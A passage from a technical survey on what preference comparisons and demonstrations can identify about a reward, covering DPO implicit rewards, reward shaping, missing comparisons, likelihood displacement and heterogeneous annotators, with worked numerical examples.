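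**Acceptance thresholds.** If a system shows only responses with a reward above 0.5, A and B pass under the true rewards, only A passes under the implicit rewards, and all three pass if 1 is added to every true reward. The comparisons support each of these rewards equally. A system can avoid this problem if annotators also compare responses with a fixed fallback, such as "I don't know", and it accepts only responses that beat the fallback. Acceptance then depends on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, which the data do determine.

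**Dividing a reward among tokens.** Suppose each response is two tokens long, and A and C begin with the same token while B begins with a different one. Annotators see only complete responses. The table gives three ways to divide the reward that all predict exactly the same choices.

| Division | First token of A and C | Second token of A | Second token of C | B in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reward on the last token | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
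| More credit for the first token | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| DPO's log ratios (β = 1) | 0.125 | 0.566 | −1.434 | −0.309 |

Under the first division, C's last token contributes nothing to the reward, while under the second it lowers the reward substantially. A developer trying to find where C went wrong would therefore reach a different conclusion from each row.

The general rule behind this table is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s of a sequential decision problem and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the proof that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

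In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and γ is 1 when there is no discounting. If every complete response has a potential of 0, the terms added along a response sum to −Φ(x), a shift that depends only on the prompt. The potentials of partial responses therefore don't affect comparisons of complete ones. For example, giving the shared first token a potential of 2 and everything else a potential of 0 turns the first row of the table into the second. Lamparth and colleagues treat a whole response as a single decision, so there are no partial responses and shaping is exactly the prompt-dependent shift.

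The policy does determine the DPO row uniquely. In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues report that others have interpreted such log ratios as credit for individual tokens. These log ratios correspond to a particular potential, β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over completions sampled from the reference policy. The first token of A and C gets a small positive score because it slightly raises this potential. This potential may be a useful measure of progress, but it depends on the reference policy, and the annotators never judged it.

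Adding the same constant to every token's reward changes the gap between responses of different lengths. An extra 0.1 per token raises the reward of a 200-token response by 10 more than that of a 100-token one. Comparisons of complete responses would reveal this change, but comparisons of equal-length fragments would not. Knox and colleagues show that such a change can alter the best policy. In their grid world, an agent loses 1 for each step it takes before reaching a goal. If the learned reward is instead +1 per step, equal-length fragments compare exactly as before, but the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

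### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers met these ambiguities earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of an annotator's choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. There are a great many, including any constant reward, which, as Cao and colleagues point out, makes every policy optimal. In the three-response example, an expert who always gives A reveals only that nothing is better than A, so the order of B and C remains unknown.

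Behaviour reveals more about the reward if the expert doesn't always choose the best response. Cao and colleagues study experts who maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how random those choices are. For a single decision, such an expert gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). With λ = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the log of the ratio between the first two is the reward gap, 1. Unlimited demonstrations by this expert would therefore determine the same gaps as unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons and leave the same shift undetermined. An unknown λ would have the same effect as an unknown noise level in the comparisons.

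With many successive decisions, the expert's policy leaves one free number for every state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any choice of long-run values v(s) for the states, exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives the states those values:

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v at the next state.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and 100 unknowns remain. The behaviour looks the same whether an expert chooses an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

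Observing a second expert can resolve this ambiguity. If the two experts share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a single constant. Text generation offers little variation of either kind, because the usual setup has no discounting and adding a token to a text produces the same longer text whoever writes it.

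The table sets out what unlimited data of each kind would determine, assuming that τ and λ are known.

| Data | Determined | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons within a prompt | Order of the responses | Size of every gap, level of each prompt |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons within a prompt | Every gap | Level of each prompt |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons within and across prompts | Every gap, including those across prompts | One constant overall |
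| Expert who always gives the best response | Which response is best | Order of the rest, every gap, every level |
| Expert who gives responses in proportion to exp(r/λ) | Every gap within a prompt | Level of each prompt |

None of these sources determines how a response's reward divides among its tokens. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments of every length would determine this, if they included comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment. Annotators would then have to judge whether half a sentence is better than no sentence, without considering how it might continue.

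In principle, then, same-prompt comparisons reveal no more about the reward than the behaviour of a suitably random expert does. In practice, they have the advantage that annotators only have to recognise a good response, not write one, and can judge responses that an expert would hardly ever give. With λ = 0.1, the expert in the example would give C only about once in 500 million responses, but an annotator can compare B with C directly.

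### Which reward is secretly in the model?

Taken literally, the claim that a language model "is secretly a reward model" is true of every language model, even one that nobody has fine-tuned. For any β and any reference policy π_ref, a model π is the best policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref), provided both π and π_ref give every response some probability. The claim is informative only once someone specifies β and the reference policy. The table shows four interpretations of the same model, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

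| Assumed reference policy | Assumed β | Implicit rewards of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.691, −0.309, −1.309 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.069, −0.031, −0.131 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 | −0.302, 1.588, 0.588 |
| The model itself | Any | 0, 0, 0 |

A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, but a wrong reference policy can also change their order, as in the third row, where A drops from best to worst. Someone who has the final model but not the reference policy therefore cannot recover the reward, even if they know the model's probabilities exactly. If they have the correct reference policy but don't know β, they can recover the order of the responses to each prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

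Ranking responses by the model's own probabilities amounts to assuming that the reference policy was uniform, which no trained language model is. This is why the implicit reward ranked pairs much better than the model's probabilities did when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral with β = 0.1.

With ideal data and the correct reference policy and β, the reward computed from a DPO model is the annotators' reward divided by their noise level and shifted by an unknown amount for each prompt. If the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy, the same calculation from that policy's log ratios recovers the reward model's differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

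It is harder to say which reward a model contains after several rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose the first round uses the accuracy rewards from the earlier example, and the second starts from the resulting model, uses it as the reference policy and applies the brevity rewards, with β = 1 in both. The final model's implicit reward is the sum of the two rewards relative to the original reference policy, up to a shift, with B ranked highest, but it is the brevity reward alone relative to the intermediate model. If the developer has deleted the intermediate model, the two rewards cannot be recovered separately from the final model's probabilities.

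## Missing and one-sided comparisons

Ideal data would compare every pair of responses to a prompt many times. A typical DPO dataset has only one pair per prompt, judged once. Most reward gaps therefore have no data, and the single judgment of the included pair records which response won but provides no win rate from which to estimate the size of the gap.

### Comparisons as a graph

If annotators compare response A with B and B with C an unlimited number of times, but never A with C, the data still determine the reward gap between A and C. For example, if A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's. Gaps add up along any chain of compared pairs, so the data determine the gap between any two responses linked by a chain. For m responses to a prompt, m − 1 compared pairs are enough if they link all the responses.

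Suppose that annotators also compare two further responses, D and E, with each other but never with A, B or C. Adding 10 to the rewards of both D and E doesn't change the reward gap between any two compared responses, so the likelihood stays the same. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) points out that no amount of data can rank items from different groups if the groups are never compared with each other.

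This ambiguity is worse than the one in ideal data. Adding a constant to every response's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding 10 to D and E alone makes the best policy give them almost all the probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that several rewards can usually maximise the likelihood, and that knowing the reward of one reference response removes the ambiguity. That works when the graph is connected, but with several groups a developer would need a known reward in each.

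A language model has too many possible responses to a prompt to list, and one pair per prompt connects only two of them, so nearly every response is in a group of its own.

### Equal losses, very different policies

Suppose annotators compare only A and B in the three-response example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The table shows two policies that fit unlimited comparisons equally well.

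| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss | Expected reward | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Optimal | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.582 | 1.575 | 1.309 |
| Mostly C | 0.073, 0.027, 0.900 | 0.582 | 0.173 | −0.542 |

Both fitted policies give A 2.72 times as much probability as B, which is all that the comparisons require. C can have any probability c, as long as A and B share the rest in the ratio 73.1 to 26.9. The expected reward is then 1.731 × (1 − c), so every solution with c above 0.42 has a lower expected reward than not training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the DPO loss stays the same if one multiplies the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor and distributes the remainder over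 the other responses in any way.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar toy case in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* to argue that DPO has solutions that RLHF does not. Their reference policy produces each of two responses with probability 0.5 and never produces a third. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If a and b are the new policy's probabilities for these two responses, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), and any policy with b = 0 and a > 0 minimises it. One such policy produces the first response with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.9. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference policy never produces. Xu and colleagues' theorem states that the policies RLHF can reach with a reward model that minimises the reward-modelling loss are a proper subset of those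 that minimise the DPO loss.

The word "proper" depends on the reference policy giving a response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so each DPO solution is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well, and RLHF has the same ambiguity. For example, a reward model that scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 4.51 predicts the choices between A and B perfectly, but its best policy gives C 90% of the time.

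The methods can still find different tied solutions. The second stage of RLHF samples responses that no annotator compared and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight possible responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also assigned too high a reward to some uncompared responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, and both methods' errors to the narrow coverage of the comparisons.

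### An energy-based alternative

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the DPO loss has no unique minimiser if some response never appears in a comparison. Text can be of any length, so some responses always go uncompared. Only one of the minimisers has implicit rewards that differ from the true rewards only by a constant for each prompt.

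They also checked a trained model for the problem. A response written for a different prompt should have a much lower reward than even the rejected response, but after DPO training, the implicit rewards of such mismatched responses were not much lower than those of rejected ones.

Their remedy starts from a different event. Instead of the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another, they model the probability that an annotator prefers y to every other possible response:

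p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / the sum over all responses y′ of exp(r(x, y′)).

This is an energy-based model with energy −r, so low-energy states are the most probable. In the example, the probabilities for A, B and C are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These probabilities determine every reward gap, so maximum likelihood has a unique solution once the implicit reward replaces r.

The uniqueness comes from assuming richer data. A record of overall favourites contains information about C, while a record of choices between A and B contains none, and no change of loss function can supply it. Hong and colleagues bridge the difference by treating each preferred response as the overall favourite. They contrast it with the rejected response and with mismatched responses from other prompts, so the loss for one record becomes

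−log[exp(r̂(x, y_w)) / (exp(r̂(x, y_w)) + exp(r̂(x, y_l)) + the sum of exp(r̂) over the mismatched responses)].

Without the mismatched responses, the loss is the same as the DPO loss. The proof of uniqueness assumes that annotators could favour only a finite set of responses to each prompt, and that all others have a reward of minus infinity. The practical method also assumes that mismatched responses are bad. This is usually safe, since a recipe is a poor answer to an arithmetic question. But mismatched responses provide little information about fluent, relevant responses that nobody compared, which a trained model is much more likely to produce.

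On a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method scored 19.2 on AlpacaEval 2, against 17.4 for DPO. The gain is hard to attribute to uniqueness, because adding a constant margin to the DPO loss, with no mismatched responses, raised the score to 22.3. The theory also predicts that the approximation error shrinks with more contrasting responses, yet the score fell from 21.1 with one mismatched response per record to 16.6 with six.

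### Why a finite estimate needs wins in both directions

Even a connected graph may not give a finite estimate when comparisons are limited. Suppose that annotators compare B with C three times and prefer B every time, which happens in 39% of such trials. The likelihood, σ(gap)³, keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. Statisticians call this problem separation.

We can see when it occurs by replacing each line in the graph with an arrow from winner to loser. Finite estimates exist, and are unique up to a common shift, exactly when every response can be reached from every other by following arrows. Equivalently, however the responses are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. This is called Ford's condition, after a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford, although Bong and Rinaldo also credit Zermelo's 1929 work with a proof.

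*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows how the fitted probability that one response beats another depends on whether arrows lead from one to the other. If arrows lead both ways, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from the first response to the second, the first has a fitted probability of 1. If they lead neither way, any probability fits the data equally well. The table applies this rule to A, B and C, with one comparison for each result.

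| Results | Fitted probability that A beats B | Fitted probability that B beats C |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | 1 | 1 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A beats B, A beats C | 1 | Any value |

The second row satisfies Ford's condition even though no pair has wins in both directions. The third row resembles datasets that pair the best of several responses with each of the others. Its graph is connected, but the comparisons don't determine the order of the losing responses.

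Ford's condition is less likely to fail when there are more comparisons. With ten comparisons of B and C instead of three, B wins all of them only 4% of the time. Bong and Rinaldo give a general condition under which failure is unlikely. Their condition is harder to meet when the graph is poorly connected or the gaps are wide, because upsets are then rare.

In DPO, separation removes the control that β is supposed to provide. If A always beats B, the loss for the pair is 0.313 at an implicit reward gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling without reaching zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that the optimal policy therefore gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. This can happen even when annotators would choose A only 80% of the time, because a few comparisons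 may still all favour A.

When each pair has only one judgement, every pair is one-sided. Disagreement between similar pairs then keeps the fitted gaps finite. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 73 of 100 pairs that differ in little else. A model that can use only length will fit a gap of about 1, just as it would if A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons. A large network can memorise each pair separately, so disagreement between pairs no longer keeps its fitted gaps finite.

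### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). In the notation used for DPO, the IPO loss for a single record is

(log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying the log ratios by β turns them into implicit rewards. The target for the gap between these rewards is 1/2, and the loss increases if the gap goes past it. If annotators compare only A and B and choose A with probability p, the best gap is p − 1/2, which is 0.231 for p = 0.731 and 0.5 for p = 1. β again determines how far the policy moves. With a uniform reference policy over the two responses, a policy trained on unanimous choices of A produces A 62% of the time when β = 1 and 99.3% of the time when β = 0.1.

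However, IPO estimates a response's average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the source of the comparisons, rather than its Bradley–Terry reward. In the three-response example, with all three equally common in the data, these win rates are 0.704 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.296 for C, counting a response against itself as an even match. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.204, whereas the reward gaps are both 1. If the source gives A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time, the win-rate gaps become 0.158 and 0.227, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. A developer who wants the hidden reward would consider this a distortion, but one who simply wants responses that win comparisons may find the win rate a sensible goal.

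Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses ranked in a strict order, with one comparison for each pair. DPO converged on always producing the top-ranked response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. They ran no experiments on language models. In Hong and colleagues' Mistral experiments, IPO scored 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO's 17.4. But those runs used β = 0.01, which sets IPO's target for the difference in log ratios at 50, so they hardly tested whether a small target helps.

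IPO does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. Azar and colleagues show that it also has infinitely many solutions when the data leave out a response the policy can give.

### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The policy that mostly gives C is an extreme case.

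A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. Annotators prefer B to C, but A is better than both, so the optimal policy gives B only 24.5% of the time, less than the reference policy does. Whether the fall is correct depends on which responses gain the probability that B loses.

The form of the loss allows such falls but does not cause them. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Gradient descent on comparisons of A with B then raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C end at 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307, so A is more probable than before. In real models, preferred responses lose probability because responses share parameters.

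Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and studied it by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each run started from a model already fine-tuned to give the preferred answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was less harmful because variants such as "yes" were among the tokens that gained the most.

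In their explanation, a model represents the text so far as one list of numbers and each token as another, and scores a token by how well the two lists match. In a simplified case, each list has one number and the score is the product of the two. The token numbers are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training can favour "No" over "Never" by increasing the number that represents the text. An increase of 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by only 1, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. When the preferred and rejected responses are alike, training on the difference between them may therefore favour a response quite different from either.

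For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which uses the model's internal representations to measure how similar two responses are. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses gained probability in low-scoring groups and lost more probability as scores rose in the other groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

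When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, displacement made the models refuse less often. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, because the models already refused most of the time. On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, but keeping more than about 15% did not, so the remedy discards most of the data. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

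Later work has found the pattern in other models, with varying severity. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, the log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses can both fall even as the gap between them widens. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. At +2, the preferred responses were still more probable than under the reference policy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement with earlier reports that DPO weakens mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability is unlikely to shift to another good one.

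### What settles the open gaps in practice

When the comparisons allow more than one solution, the policy that training produces depends largely on how the network generalises. Suppose a reward model scores responses by length alone, and A has 300 words and B has 200. Adding 1 to the reward for every 100 words fits the comparisons of A with B perfectly. The model also scores C correctly if C has 100 words, but if C has 400 words, the model scores it above A, and the best policy with β = 1 gives C 66.5% of the time. That policy's expected true reward is 0.58, compared with 1 for the reference policy.

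A policy trained with DPO also generalises. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response and a response with a similar meaning both became more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. When they trained on many pairs, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to updates for one response changing the probabilities of others.

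Early stopping limits the score gaps that one-sided data produce. When each response has its own score, gradient descent widens the gap of a one-sided pair ever more slowly, and once the gap is large, doubling the number of steps adds only about 0.7 to it. The learning rate and the length of training therefore help control how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which is β's role. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, DPO's score on the benchmark MT-Bench fell quickly after the first pass through the data. Azar and colleagues suspect that RLHF benefits from a similar effect, because developers regularise reward models and stop training well short of infinite rewards. A policy trained on such a reward model stays closer to the reference policy than one trained on a perfectly fitted reward model.

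Explicit regularisation puts the extra assumption into the loss or the data. One way is to limit the size of the rewards. Bong and Rinaldo note that this guarantees an estimate but requires choosing the limit in advance, which they consider unrealistic in many settings. If a response won all its comparisons, the limit determines its estimate. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead adjusts the win counts so that they always satisfy Ford's condition. For example, adding half a win to each side turns a 3–0 record into 3.5–0.5, which gives a gap of log 7, or 1.95. Doing the same for pairs that nobody compared would keep the estimate finite and place C halfway between A and B, but C's position would come entirely from the adjustment.

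Developers often add a supervised term, −log π(y_w | x), to counter displacement by rewarding a high probability for the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with such a term, and the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The paper has no run without the term, so the term's contribution to this stability is unknown. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence with alternatives chosen to resist displacement.

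The supervised term also determines the probability of responses that nobody compared. With unlimited comparisons of A and B and β = 1, DPO with this term gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0. The expected reward is 1.731, which is higher than under the optimal policy, but the regularised value is lower, at 1.21 instead of 1.31. This works well only because C is the worst response. If C's true reward were 5, C would be the best response, but the comparisons of A and B would be the same and training would still reduce C's probability to 0.

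## Annotators who disagree or do not follow the assumed choice model

Maximum likelihood returns a reward even if no single Bradley–Terry reward generated the annotators' choices. Collecting more comparisons will not reveal this mismatch, even if annotators compare every pair of responses many times, unless someone checks the model's fit.

### What a pooled fit estimates

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitted reward is the one whose predicted preference rates come closest to the actual rates. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the two rates for each pair, averaged over pairs, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the dataset. These weights affect the fitted reward if the Bradley–Terry model is false, but not if it is true, because then one reward matches the actual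 rates for every pair.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A, and nobody makes mistakes. A then beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward of B is 0.31 higher than that of A, which implies that A beats B 42% of the time instead of 60%. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, the fit would put A first, even with the same annotators.

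Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when the data compare all pairs equally often, the pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Here the averages are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The fit ranks responses this way because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and the predicted rate rises with the response's reward. DPO's implicit reward therefore ranks responses by the same win rates that IPO estimates directly.

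### Pooled reward and average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, which instructions they received and what they know that the model isn't given. A developer who must pool choices made under different hidden contexts might hope to recover the average reward, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) treats as the right target for a single policy serving everyone.

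A pooled fit need not recover even the sign of an average gap. Suppose that for 60% of annotators, A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and for the other 40% it is 4 lower. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average. But if everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, A wins

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.536

of the comparisons, and the fitted gap is +0.14. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, the policy trained on this gap gives A 81% of the time. The best policy for the average reward would give A less than 2% of the time.

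The error arises because the logistic function flattens out, so once annotators nearly always reject A, disliking it more barely changes their votes. If the minority's gap were −40, the average would fall to −14.8, but A would still win 52.8% of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* describes a general pattern in which weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the minority. Suppose that the gap for including it is −0.1 for 80% of users and +5 for the other 20%, for an average of +0.92. If users choose without error, responses that include the information lose 80% of comparisons. If users follow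 the Bradley–Terry model, the nearly indifferent majority splits almost evenly and those responses win 58% of the time. Noise in the choices again provides some evidence about the size of a preference, though in the previous example it did not provide enough.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without that noise, when each choice is certain once the hidden context is known, no method can always recover even the ranking by average reward from unlimited comparisons. In the grant example, gaps of −5 for the majority and +0.1 for the minority would leave the error-free votes unchanged but make the average −3.98. They also show that the pooled ranking is correct if hidden context shifts the reward of every response by independent random amounts with the same distribution. Careless slips might meet this condition, but a grant that matters only to poorer students does not.

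They tested the effect on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts, so discarding the helpfulness judgements was not a solution.

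Their remedy is to fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context may matter for that response, and a cautious developer can score each response by the low end of its distribution. One version of this scoring reduced the jailbreak figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. These tests covered only reward models, so they do not show how a policy trained on the cautious scores would behave.

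### What pairs conceal about who disagrees

A developer might try to learn which preferences exist and how common each one is, instead of averaging over annotators. Pairwise votes can be useless for this. The table compares a population that ranks A, B and C at random with one in which half rank them A-B-C and half C-B-A.

| | Everyone ranks at random | Half A-B-C, half C-B-A |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 50% | 50% |
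| B preferred to C | 50% | 50% |
| A preferred to C | 50% | 50% |
| Favourite is A, B or C | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Full ranking is A-B-C | 17% | 50% |

Equal rewards for all three responses fit the pairwise votes of both populations perfectly, so a good Bradley–Terry fit is no evidence that annotators share a reward. Fitting distributions fails here too, because identical distributions of any width predict 50–50 votes. Asking each annotator for a favourite among the three would distinguish the populations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the further possibility that annotators who seem to disagree are indifferent and had to choose because the form offered no tie.

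Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) generalize this contrast in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume the linear reward from earlier, η · φ(x, y), with known features φ and weights η that vary between annotators with an unknown distribution f. There are infinitely many anonymous annotators, and each makes one choice. If each choice is between two responses, f is not identifiable. In the proof, half the annotators have weights η and half have −η, so choices on every pair split 50–50 whatever η is.

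With three or more options, an annotator picks y with probability exp(η · φ(x, y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options shown. Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and others the theorem that f is then identifiable, provided that:

- each choice is among at least three responses;
- η is independent of the features of the responses shown, so no type of annotator systematically sees different material;
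- the features of the responses vary over an open set that includes the point where all of them are zero;
- if m_k is the average of ‖η‖^k, every m_k is finite and the sum of m_k^(−1/k) over k = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite.

The last requirement, the Carleman condition, rules out some distributions with very heavy tails but allows normal and uniform ones. Real datasets can only approximate the third requirement because they have a finite number of responses. The theorem requires only each annotator's favourite, not a full ranking. Suppose half the annotators have rewards (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C and half have (0, 1, 2). All pairs still split evenly, but B is the favourite only 24.5% of the time, instead of the 33.3% that random choice would give.

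The severity of the limit on pairs depends on what else the developer assumes. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are exactly two types of annotator, each following its own Bradley–Terry model over at least five items, pairwise votes determine both sets of rewards and the size of each group, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never fall in this set, but two groups of equal size with exactly opposed preferences do.

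The two results are consistent because Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights. If a subgroup is split equally between people with weights η and −η, its votes split evenly on every pair. Replacing those weights with 2η and −2η would not change any win rate. Ruling out such replacements requires knowing that only two types exist, which a developer rarely knows.

Several comparisons from the same annotator can also help identify that person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights are identifiable if the feature differences in the person's pairs span the whole feature space. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, this takes at least 768 different pairs per person. Identifying the weights also requires knowing how often the person would prefer each response in a pair, which a single judgement doesn't provide.

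### Fitting a policy for each type of annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which trains several copies of the language model, one for each presumed type of annotator. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data from unlabelled groups.

The expectation step computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given the annotator's choices. Suppose there are two types, A and B, of equal size, and an annotator has made three choices. If the current policy for type A gives each choice probability 0.731 and the current policy for type B gives each 0.269, the annotator belongs to type A with probability 0.731³ / (0.731³ + 0.269³) = 0.95. After one choice, that probability would be 0.73.

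The maximisation step sets each type's share of the population to the average probability, across annotators, of belonging to that type. It then trains each type's policy with the DPO loss, weighting each annotator's records by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. When annotators choose among three responses, the loss uses the probability of the chosen response, computed from the implicit rewards of all three.

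Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with simulated annotators. In one dataset, each annotator answered 32 opinion questions according to national polls. In the other, each annotator had one of three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice between phrases. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that the best policy for each group ranked correctly.

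| Group | One DPO policy | EM-DPO, pairs | EM-DPO, three options | DPO given the true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1 | 71.0 | – | 70.3 |
| Indonesia | 73.2 | 71.5 | – | 74.0 |
| Mexico | 75.4 | 74.7 | – | 73.8 |
| Pakistan | 75.4 | 76.7 | – | 77.9 |
| Personality 1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | 51.2 | 55.0 | 58.4 | 77.3 |
| Personality 3 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 71.0 |

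Choices among three options improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was still far below that reached with the true group labels, so recovery from this dataset was poor even though the preferences are identifiable with unlimited data. Part of the gain could also be because a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

EM-DPO also produced larger implicit reward gaps than ordinary DPO in all four countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues count as a success. For estimating a reward, however, a larger gap is better only if it is closer to the true gap. They also acknowledge that the result of expectation-maximisation depends on its starting point and that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into a few types.

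### Choices that follow regret

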